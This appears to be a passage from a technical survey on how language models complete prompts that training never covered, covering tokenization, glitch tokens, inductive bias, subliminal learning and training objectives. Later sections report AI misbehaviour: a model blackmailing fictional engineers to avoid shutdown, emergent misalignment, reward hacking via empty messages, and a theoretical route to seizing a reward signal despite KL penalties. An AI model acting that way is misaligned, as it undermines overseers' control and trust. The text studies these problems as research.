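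Ghosh and Jyothi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, using 30 copies of each question with different splits. Averaged over all languages, accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent. They call this an effective remedy, but accuracy on canonical prompts rose just as much, from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on 30 identical canonical copies instead gave 73.7 per cent on random splits, so varying the splits added about one percentage point.

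### Prompts that end inside a token

Although users cannot type an impossible split, they can stop typing in the middle of a token. Xu and colleagues give the example "natural language processin". The tokenizer splits the last word into "process" + "in", and Llama-3.2-1B gives the missing "g" a probability of 0.002. In the training data "processing" is always a single token, so "g" never follows "process" + "in".

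This failure has a different cause from the ones above. The prompt is possible, because a text could contain a typing error or an invented word that starts with "processin". The loss therefore constrains the next token, and it favours anything but "g". The model predicts token sequences correctly, but the user wanted a prediction about text.

In English the problem is easy to avoid by ending the prompt after a complete word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and between 14 and 25 per cent of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. German compounds and the punctuation in program code cause similar trouble. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a given sentence and supplied the first part of the answer, which stopped at a natural boundary that was not a token boundary. For comparison, they moved the end of the prompt back to the nearest token boundary. Qwen3-32B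 gave the right continuation this often:

| Text | Prompt ends at a token boundary (%) | Prompt ends inside a token (%) | Inside a token, with ByteSampler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.92 | 15.36 | 100 |
| German | 89.45 | 16.43 | 100 |
| Code | 88.48 | 5.05 | 100 |

Accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points across all the models tested. Larger models did no better than small ones and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, which a lower loss should lead to.

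ByteSampler works at inference time and leaves the network unchanged. It uses the model's probabilities to sample from all valid token sequences that cover the typed text, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. "Processing" is one such token for the prompt above. The model's joint distribution already contained the right answer, and the error came from putting a token boundary where the user stopped typing.

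### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Some single tokens are almost absent from the training data even though anybody can type them. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of texts and train the network on another, so the vocabulary can include strings that rarely or never appear in the training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's vocabulary. Its frequency in the training corpus is zero or close to zero, but the source may well give it a positive probability, since people do write it.

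In models with separate input and output vectors for each token, training changes a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the input, apart from any weight decay. The input vector of an unseen token therefore stays near its starting value or, with weight decay, shrinks towards zero, and the rest of the network is never trained on it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these signs to find candidate tokens and then prompted each model to repeat them. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1 per cent. In most models, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary met this criterion. For OLMo, whose training data are public, their indicators closely matched how often each token occurred in those data.

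The problem is worse when the tokenizer and the network are trained on different text. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 200 of its 999 candidates failed the repetition test. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same corpus for both, and only 10 of its 993 candidates failed.

Training explains why the model fails to repeat such a token. It lowers a token's output probability wherever another token comes next, which for an unseen token is at every position in the training data. The data do not determine what the model writes instead.

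Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, use a much wider definition, counting a token as a glitch token if a model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 12 to 20 per cent of the vocabulary in the ten models they tested. Many of these tokens are probably common in training, because a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. They repair glitch tokens by replacing each one with a different tokenization of the same text. This fixed 85 per cent of them on average, or 82 per cent when counting only tokens the model could not repeat.

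The replacement is usually a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. In these cases, a network handles a split with probability zero better than a token that occurs in training, though rarely. The success of the repair depends on the split. Tang and colleagues repaired 87.5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B by searching for the best split of each token, while undoing the tokenizer's last merge repaired only 42 per cent.

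The 2026 forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* has been cited as evidence of glitch tokens in current models, but it seems to describe something else. A user reports strange answers from Claude Opus 5 to the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash, and attributes them to the model behaving like a base model and completing the unfinished prompt. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that an instruction-tuned model can slip back into continuing the user's text on a prompt that anybody can type.

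### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

Non-canonical splits show that exact zeros also occur outside toy languages. These prompts are unusually easy for a model to handle, though, because each has the same text as a canonically tokenized prompt, and the training data contain a great deal of evidence about how tokens make up words. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" + "aries". A network that has learned how its tokens are spelled can connect the two words, so learning to spell lowers the loss on ordinary text. It also helps the network handle splits that never occur in training.

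The canonical twin also gives testers a standard, since they know which answer the model gives to the same question in its usual form. A prompt that describes a situation nobody has written about has no such twin, so a model's score on scrambled tokens is weak evidence about how it would respond to an unfamiliar request in ordinary spelling. The chess boards with a third queen came closer to that kind of novelty. An unfamiliar request probably has a tiny positive probability under the source instead of zero, but training loss constrains its completion almost as little.

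## If the loss does not choose the completion, what does?

A trained model completes every prompt, even those to which the loss gives no weight. Inductive bias determines the completions of these zero-weight prompts. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) traces this bias to a model's architecture and learning algorithm. In the simplest language models, the bias is a rule that somebody wrote down, but in a neural network it is a side effect of many design choices, which makes it much harder to work out.

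### Rules for contexts without counts

An n-gram model estimates the probability of y after a context x by dividing the number of times y follows x by the number of times x occurs. If x occurs five times and y never follows it, the estimate is 0/5, or zero. This estimate may be poor, but more data can correct it. If x never occurs, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined, and more data will not help if x has zero probability under the source.

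When a context has no counts, back-off uses the counts of a shorter one. The usual rule drops the oldest tokens first, on the assumption that recent tokens matter most. For the source that produces only "ab" and "aabb", this rule reduces "aba" to "a" and predicts b with probability 2/3. A rule that dropped the newest token first would reduce "aba" to "ab". In this source the end token always follows an initial "ab", so the model would stop at once.

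If the model backs off only when the whole prefix has no count, both rules give the same predictions at every reachable prefix, so no test on texts from the source can distinguish them. But anyone can read the rule and calculate what the model will predict after "aba".

### A smaller class of models

Allowing fewer models is another way to settle the missing predictions. Suppose a source begins every text with "a" and follows every "a" with "b". After each "b", it adds another "a" with probability 0.3 and stops with probability 0.7. It produces "ab" 70 per cent of the time, "abab" 21 per cent of the time, and so on. No text begins with "b", so the prompt "b" has probability zero.

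Now allow only models whose prediction depends on the last token. Such a model has a single distribution for use after b, wherever the b stands. The b's in second and fourth place determine its probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, and the model has to use the same numbers after an initial b. Models that can see more of the prefix have more freedom. The table shows whether the data determine the next-token distribution, counting the start of the text as a token:

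| Prompt | Model sees the last token | Model sees the last two tokens | Model sees the whole prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | yes | no | no |
| bb | yes | no | no |
| ba | yes | yes | no |
| bab | yes | yes | no |

Non-identifiability therefore depends on the class of models allowed. Even within the smallest class here, if the vocabulary contains a letter c that the source never uses, the loss does not determine what the model predicts after c, because c never appears in the data.

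A restriction only helps if it is true, and sometimes the data show that it is false. For example, no model that uses only the last token can fit the source of "ab" and "aabb". The best such model gives these texts probabilities of 4/9 and 4/81 and has a loss of about 2.75 bits, compared with a minimum of one bit. That model's prediction after "aba" is unique, but it comes from an assumption that the data contradict.

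A false restriction can also go undetected, because data can test a restriction only at reachable prefixes. Suppose the texts "ab", "abab" and so on come from a model that always stops after an initial b. The last-token model fits these texts perfectly, yet after the prompt "b" it adds an a 30 per cent of the time.

### Weights shared between prompts

Transformers are much more flexible than these small models. In the aⁿbⁿ experiments, the same architecture could learn to balance most impossible prompts or none. Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive biases to a prior distribution over models, because training reaches some models more often than others that are equally good. They suggest that a property the loss leaves open may become identifiable once we consider which solutions the optimizer can reach.

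If a model stored every conditional distribution separately, gradient descent would leave those for unreachable prefixes at their initial values. But a neural network computes all its predictions with the same weights, so an update for one prefix also changes the predictions after others. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses how a gradient step on one input changes the output for another.

A very small network shows how this can settle a completion. Take the source of "ab" and "aabb" again. Once a text contains a b, two rules predict the rest equally well. One adds a b if there are more a's than b's, and the other adds a b if the length so far is odd. Both rules stop otherwise. They disagree on the impossible prompt "abb", where the counting rule stops and the length rule adds a b. Let the network compute a score for adding b:

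score = u · (number of a's − number of b's) + v · (1 if the length is odd, 0 if even) − 5

The network adds b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)) and otherwise stops. Both bracketed quantities are 1 after "aab" and 0 after "ab" and "aabb", so the loss depends only on u + v. When training has raised this sum to 10, the network adds b with probability 0.993 after "aab" and 0.007 after "ab", however the sum is divided between u and v.

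After "abb", however, the score is v − u − 5. Every gradient step changes u and v by the same amount, so v − u keeps its starting value however long training lasts. If both weights start at 0, the network adds b after "abb" with probability 0.007. If u starts at 0 and v at 8, the probability is 0.95.

The optimizer and the architecture matter too. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the difference between u and v gradually disappears, and the network stops after "abb" from either starting point. If the architecture represents an odd length by 3 rather than 1, gradient descent increases v three times as fast as u, and each unit of v counts three times as much in the score. When u and v start at zero, the length term supplies nine tenths of the sum, and the probability of b after "abb" is again 0.95. Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a network with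 billions of weights, because nobody knows all the competing rules in advance.

Researchers can still measure some biases. Someya and colleagues studied local entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given only the few symbols before it. They rearranged English texts in reversible ways, for example by moving all the symbols in even positions to the front. This changes the local entropy but not the entropy of whole texts, so the lowest possible loss stays the same. They found that both LSTMs and Transformers nevertheless learned the texts less well as local entropy rose, and found the same in artificial languages.

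Neural networks thus learn patterns between neighbouring symbols more easily, which resembles the priority the back-off rule gives to recent tokens. But the experiment measured how well networks learn possible texts, not whether they also give priority to recent tokens when completing impossible prompts.

### A preference for short programs

Mészáros and colleagues ask how a rational predictor should complete an impossible prompt. Their answer builds on the work of Ray Solomonoff, who proposed predicting with a weighted mixture of all computable explanations of the data, with more weight on simpler ones. They measure the simplicity of a list of conditionals q by K(q), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes all its probabilities. The list starts with a weight of 2^(−K(q)), so each additional bit halves the weight. After the training data D, its weight is proportional to

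2^(−K(q)) · q(D)

where q(D) is the probability that q gives to the training texts. To complete a prompt, the predictor averages the predictions of all the lists, using these weights.

Solomonoff's mixture consists of joint distributions and gives every computable sequence a positive probability, so it has no zero-probability prompts. But it predicts how a single sequence continues, so the training texts and the prompt would have to form one long text. Mészáros and colleagues keep them separate by updating the mixture weights on the training data but not on the prompt. Their mixture then has to consist of lists of conditional distributions, because a joint distribution does not define what follows a zero-probability prompt.

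In Solomonoff's theory the starting weights matter little in the long run, because the predictions converge to the true probabilities on sequences from the source. On impossible prompts the starting weights matter forever. Suppose the shortest program for the balancing model, which completes "aba" to "abab", has 10 bits, and the one for the stopping model has 13. (Real programs would be longer.) Their starting weights are in the ratio

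2^(−10) : 2^(−13) = 8 : 1

Both models give the same probability q(D) to any collection D of texts from the source, so the ratio stays at 8 to 1. If no other list fits the data, the mixture predicts b after "aba" with probability 8/9 and the end token with probability 1/9, however many texts D contains.

A 5-bit program that gives each training text half as much probability as the other two do starts with 32 times the weight of the balancing model, but each text halves its relative weight. After 25 texts, it has about a millionth of the balancing model's weight. The weights of the other two stay in the same ratio however many texts are added, because both give each text the same probability.

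Mészáros and colleagues argue informally that this prior is consistent with rule extrapolation. For aⁿbⁿ, however, a preference for short programs may favour incomplete rule extrapolation. Once the text contains a b, a short program for this language could add b's until there are as many as a's, then stop. Given an impossible prompt with too many a's, this program would restore the balance, but given one with too many b's, it would stop at once and leave the numbers unequal. To balance these prompts as well, it would need an extra instruction to add a's, which it would never use on the language itself. Without that instruction, the program would score the same on the eight-letter test prompts as the best ordinary Transformer run in the earlier experiment.

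Nobody can run the predictor with this prior exactly, because no algorithm can compute K for every list. Mészáros and colleagues accept this and offer the predictor as a guide for building and judging practical models.

A deeper problem is that K depends on a reference machine, the idealized computer on which the programs run. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. In ordinary prediction, enough data outweigh any such constant, but training data contain no impossible prompts, so they can't outweigh it there. If the stopping model takes 10 bits on some machine and the balancing model takes 13, the stopping model gets eight times the weight, and more training data won't change that ratio. The rule "choose the simplest explanation" is therefore incomplete until somebody picks the machine, and it is unclear which machine would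 correspond to a trained Transformer.

The published formula also contains a small mistake: it divides the weights by the source's probability of the data. In the example, this gives weights of 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), which add up to about 0.001 instead of 1. Dividing by the mixture's probability of the data, as Solomonoff's formula does, gives 8/9 and 1/9, which have the same 8 to 1 ratio.

### Equal loss and flat minima

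The simplicity prior describes an ideal predictor. Earlier work had shown that real optimizers are more likely to reach some networks than others with the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated texts from an artificial grammar, so they knew that the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They trained a Transformer with 235 million parameters to fill in masked words, once normally and once with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. A linear classifier predicted a grammatical category from the normal network's internal representations with 89.9 per cent accuracy, and from the other's with 83.1 per cent.

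Liu and colleagues explain the difference by flatness. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Training uses small random batches of text, and because the missing word remains uncertain even for a perfect model, each batch still changes the weights after the loss has reached its minimum. These changes are largest in the directions where the loss curves most. Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that the weights then drift along the set of perfect solutions towards flatter ones. Their measure of curvature was 8.0 for the normal network and 19.3 for the other.

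These experiments used text from the training distribution and models that fill in blanks instead of continuing a prompt. They show that training chooses between representations, but they don't show how it completes impossible prompts. A theorem in the same paper comes closer to showing this. It concerns a one-layer Transformer that fills in a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets. The network can do this perfectly by counting brackets or by combining many random features of the string. Liu and colleagues prove that, in this simple case, the flattest solution counts brackets, a rule that extends beyond the training data. Retraining the output layer on a few labelled strings, including unbalanced ones, will then very probably make the network give the correct difference between the numbers of left and right brackets for every string of the same length.

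### From one random seed to another

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and usually also the order of its training texts. If inductive bias settled every completion in the same way, models that differ only in their seeds would agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They trained none of the models themselves but used five published runs of each size, and measured the average KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions on ordinary text. They found four phases:

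| Training steps | Change between runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly any; all predictions are close to uniform |
| 16 to 256 | The runs become much more alike as they learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They move apart as they begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | They slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs moved closer to the source but further from one another. This is possible because they first shared a large error, ignoring context, and later made smaller errors that differed between runs. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

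The averages combine very different results for common and rare tokens. The runs ended up close together when the next token in the text was common, but further apart than before training when it was rare. Fehlauer and colleagues sorted their results by the frequency of the next token, not the probability of the prefix, and took all their prefixes from real text, so their findings don't measure disagreement on zero-probability prompts. But if runs disagree even where the loss constrains them a little, there is no reason to expect them to agree on these prompts, where it doesn't constrain them at all.

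The differences can also affect behaviour that developers care about. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models' refusal rates on unusual prompts correlate at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run and at 0.811 between separate runs on the same data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect of the starting point that they called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contain no questions about animals, so this question is a zero-probability prompt under those data,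 and a student could match the numbers perfectly whatever animal it named.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for a teacher and a student with the same initial weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait by a small step d, which moves its weights to θ₀ + d. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. For a small d, the outputs of the two networks differ by about J d, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, one gradient step with learning rate η changes its weights by

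s = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

d · s = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher unless d leaves all these outputs unchanged. If d was a gradient step on a loss that measures the trait, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails if the two networks start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for reasons unrelated to the trait.

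*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem holds only near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined this in a small network with two sets of outputs. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits with one set. The student imitated only the other set, yet it still learned something about digits. The two gradients stayed weakly but positively aligned throughout training, and this alignment contributed to what the student learned.

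*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires a shared initialization, because a student can recover the right trait from a pattern in the numbers only if its internal structure resembles the teacher's. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without a shared initialization. They compared students with controls trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The table shows the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the median gain among those students. "Data" means the order of the training texts for Pythia and the choice of corpus for OLMo.

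| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls (%) | Pythia: median gain (percentage points) | OLMo: students above all controls (%) | OLMo: median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization and data | 97 | 35.3 | 86 | 9.6 |
| Initialization only | 47 | 6.0 | 37 | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16 | 1.9 | 48 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 | 37 | 2.5 |

A shared initialization is therefore not necessary, though in Pythia it makes the effect much stronger. In OLMo, sharing the corpus helped slightly more than sharing the initialization. Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 per cent. Traits must also be able to pass between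 models in ways the theorem does not describe.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a small correction to the weights instead of changing them all. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and vanished with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model without instruction tuning. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Together, the results show that the fine-tuning method matters and that LoRA is not essential in every model.

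Nief and colleagues also found that a student model may show its new trait in only one context. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. They then asked the student for its favourite animal, a question whose answer the training numbers did not determine. It mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under the same system prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent under Qwen's usual one.

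### Are the biases reliable enough?

One view is that inductive biases are strong and regular enough to make this freedom harmless. Networks often complete zero-probability prompts in an orderly way, and larger models trained from different random seeds become more alike late in training. Reizinger and colleagues list known biases towards sparse solutions, towards functions that change little when the input changes, and towards learning simple functions before complex ones. They suggest that non-identifiability "may be a feature, not a bug". The training loss does not describe everything people want from a model, and a useful bias can supply what is missing.

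The opposing view is that nobody understands the biases well enough to rely on them. Reizinger and colleagues themselves write that it is unclear which biases are useful for natural language, especially for complex tasks such as reasoning. In a 2025 paper on self-supervised learning, which includes language modelling, they add that identifiability theory does not consider initialization, and that its results on other inductive biases are missing or do not reflect practical choices. The dispute over subliminal learning supports this view. In 2026, researchers published opposite conclusions about whether it needs a shared initialization and whether it survives full fine-tuning.

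The evidence favours the second view for any particular prompt. The known biases are tendencies, measured mostly in small networks or on possible texts, and nobody can yet use them to predict a large model's completion without running the model. Developers can check whether chance determined a completion by training several models with different seeds and seeing whether they disagree on the prompt. If the models agree, the bias is strong there, but it may still favour a wrong completion.

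Suppose a model's only calendar data covers the years 1901 to 2099, when every fourth year is a leap year. The simplest rule that fits these years makes 2100 a leap year, and models trained from many seeds might well agree on it. But 2100 will not be a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A bias towards simple rules works only when the unseen case follows the same pattern as the data.

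## Can different data or a different objective settle the completions?

Developers do not have to leave rare and impossible prompts to inductive bias. They can change the training so that the loss covers more of them. Many training objectives for language models have the form

loss = Σ w(x) · D( model's prediction after x, target after x )

where w(x) is the weight of the prefix x and D measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from a target. In pretraining, w(x) is the prefix probability π(x), and the source supplies the target. To settle the completion of "aba", a new objective has to give "aba" some weight and also provide a good target there.

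### Adding data for every prompt

If developers draw a small share λ of the training texts from a second source that can produce any text, every prefix has positive probability, so only one list of conditionals minimizes the loss. But for prefixes the original source never produces, the second source alone determines the completion.

If the earlier language of "ab" and "aabb" is mixed with a second source that chooses a, b or the end token with probability 1/3 each, a perfect model of the mixture gives each of the three a probability of 1/3 after "aba", however small λ is. The completion is now identifiable, but only as uniform noise. Add-λ smoothing gave the same probabilities.

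The added weight is also spread over so many prompts that it removes strict non-identifiability but not ε-non-identifiability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. If random texts make up 1 per cent of the source, each of these prompts gains a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹. Reversing a 99-to-1 preference after one of them would then raise the loss by only about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ nats.

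Useful extra data therefore focus on prompts that matter and pair them with completions that somebody chose, like the oracle's texts in the aⁿbⁿ experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a case from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. In tests where the model could act through tools, it sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to the gap in the data, and suspect that where safety data are missing, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

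Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations similar to the tests, each with an acceptable response, reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Both training sets used the same kind of prompts, so most of the improvement came from better completions.

Enlarging this dataset to 85 million tokens cut the rate to about 1 per cent. Just 3 million tokens of different data, chats in which users ask for advice about their own dilemmas, had the same effect and led to better results on a broader set of tests. These chats did not cover the test situations, so their effect depended on how the network generalized from one kind of prompt to another. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot train on every scenario in which the model might misbehave.

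### Training on the model's own outputs

Teacher forcing uses only prefixes from the data, but a model in use continues its own text. An early mistake can lead to a prefix that training never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. This problem, called exposure bias, is older than language models. For example, a car trained to imitate human drivers may drift slightly towards the edge of the road and have no examples of how to recover. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of imitation learning. It cites a proof that training with the log loss can avoid the build-up of errors entirely if the class of models contains the true source. A perfect model never generates an unreachable prefix itself, but a user can still type one.

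On-policy training addresses exposure bias by letting the model write and then correcting what it wrote. In on-policy distillation, a second model, the teacher, gives its own next-token distribution after every prefix of the student's text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* credits DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm in which the teacher evaluates the situations that the student gets into. A common objective is the reverse KL divergence. With q for the student, t for the teacher and π_q for the student's prefix probabilities, it is

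KL(q||t) = Σ π_q(x) · KL( q(· | x) || t(· | x) )

This is the earlier prefix formula with the two models swapped. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that it combines two separate choices. The model that generates the texts determines which prefixes have weight, and the direction of the KL divergence determines how to compare the predictions at those prefixes.

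If a student wrongly adds an a after "ab" 1 per cent of the time, "aba" has a weight of 0.005 instead of zero, because half of the student's texts begin with "ab". The teacher's completion of "aba" now affects the loss. But training also reduces the probability of the extra a, and once that falls to one in a million, the weight of "aba" is 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the limit, the loss no longer constrains the student's completion of "aba" at all. If the teacher is the balancing model without any leak, the stopping model's reverse KL divergence from the teacher is exactly zero, because neither model ever generates "aba".

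In practice, developers start each text with a prompt from a fixed collection, and the student writes only the response. The weight of a prefix is the probability of its starting prompt times the probability that the student writes the rest. If a prompt is not in the collection, prefixes that start with it have zero weight, however many responses the student writes to other prompts. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which replaces the teacher with a score for each response.

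*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a similar theorem for networks that predict how an environment changes. Training them on their own predictions reduces errors in familiar states but not in states that neither kind of training visits. The proof assumes that predictions do not change where there are no data. In a network with shared weights they may change, but the loss does not control how.

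### Can the teacher handle the student's mistakes?

A student's mistakes may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as to the student. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and ignores that the ice melts. The teacher penalizes the words that lead to this mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the reasoning before it.

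*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a teacher continues such texts. Qwen3-4B solved 61.0 per cent of a set of competition problems from scratch, but only 28.9 per cent when continuing from the first half of a weaker student's answer. Some of the drop may reflect the difficulty of the task, since there was no comparison with the teacher's own half-finished answers. Training the teacher to reach correct answers from the student's unfinished ones raised its accuracy on them to 49.9 per cent, but lowered its accuracy from scratch by 6.6 points. The student that learned from the trained teacher scored 35.3 per cent instead of 31.5.

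Another approach is to use the teacher only where it is reliable. *O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the loss to the first 20 per cent of each answer, before the student's errors accumulate. Combined with a different divergence, this improved average scores by up to 5.3 points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher's distribution after a failed line of reasoning as a mixture of continuing the error and turning back. Continuing the error resembles the way base models continue a misspelled prompt with more misspellings. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this tendency can harm the student. When they trained students only on problems that the students often failed, accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the students' predictions moved closer to the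 teacher's. The same procedure raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6 to 48.2 per cent. Several of the eight results rest on a test of only 30 problems, and one configuration's result ranged from no change to a loss of 20 points depending on the seed, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

On-policy training is not always better than training on the teacher's texts, even when the teacher is good. Piskorz and colleagues varied the source of the texts and kept everything else fixed. The best average accuracy on three tasks was 72 per cent with the student's texts and 73 per cent with the teacher's. The student's texts did help on versions of an arithmetic task that were harder than those in training, but this advantage often disappeared after reinforcement learning.

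### Penalizing distance from a trusted model

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards strange responses that happen to score well. Developers often counter this with a penalty for moving away from a base model b that they trust more. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, write the objective as

J(q) = average over training prompts x of [ average reward − β · KL( q(· | x) || b(· | x) ) ]

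where β sets the strength of the penalty. For each training prompt, the best possible model reweights the base model's responses:

q(y | x) ∝ b(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this formula. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, but a rare one can become common. For example, if a response has probability 0.001 under the base model and gets a reward of 1, all other responses get 0, and β is 0.1, its probability rises to about 0.96.

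Both the reward and the penalty are averages over training prompts, so the objective does not depend on the model's responses to any other prompt. Even on training prompts, the penalty works only if developers compute it on responses that the model currently generates. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. Song and colleagues prove that it can produce a model with infinite reverse KL divergence from the base model, because the trained model may give probability to responses outside the set. Adding a penalty computed on newly generated responses corrects this, but only for the training prompts.

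Shared weights can nevertheless carry the effect of a penalty to other prompts. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Such fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A KL penalty largely prevented this, even though they computed it only on the fine-tuning data.

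Mixing in randomly chosen general instructions worked less well and made answers less coherent. The best method overall was to mix in examples that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one does. The KL penalty hindered the learning of harmless tasks that required new behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that a little further training without the penalty brings the misalignment back.

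### What a small KL budget can buy

The base model only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to this imitator without staying close to the people. Pretraining makes KL(people||imitator) small and the penalty keeps KL(agent||imitator) small, but together they put no limit on KL(agent||people). Suppose the people never take some action, the imitator takes it once in 200 times but otherwise matches them, and the agent matches the imitator exactly. Then KL(people||imitator) is about 0.005 nats and KL(agent||imitator) is zero, but KL(agent||people) is infinite.

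The simplicity prior from the previous section shows how this can happen on an impossible prompt. After "aba", the mixture of the balancing model and the stopping model gave b a probability of 8/9 and the end token 1/9. Even if the imitated people would always add b, an agent rewarded for short texts can stop every time with a KL divergence from the mixture of only ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. More data do not change the mixture's weights, so this divergence stays the same.

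Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator, a Solomonoff mixture of all computable models of the trusted people. Let E be an event that has never happened before. For every model in the mixture, there is another that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward. The second program is longer by at most

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits

Here K is again the length of the shortest program. U is the reward function, v is the level of reward to exceed, which can be anything below the maximum, and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gives to the history so far. The constant d covers the code that searches for a suitable plan. Since the two models have made the same predictions so far, the data cannot change their relative weights. After E, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan a weight of at least 2^(−Δ), and an agent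 can adopt this plan at a cost of at most Δ bits of KL divergence over its whole future. (The published bound divides Δ by log 2, which makes it slightly looser.)

The bound does not explicitly depend on the amount of training data. More data rule out some candidates for E, so the simplest event that has yet to happen takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows that a near-optimal plan incurs only a small KL penalty. To conclude that the plan is harmful, they also assume that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, and that the agent is clever enough to find that behaviour.

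They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a small classifier rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. The KL penalty also used Mixtral as the base model, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to send empty messages, which often led the student to send empty replies. The classifier scored these as neutral, for half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's messages better in 84.7 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7 per cent with the 20-nat agent.

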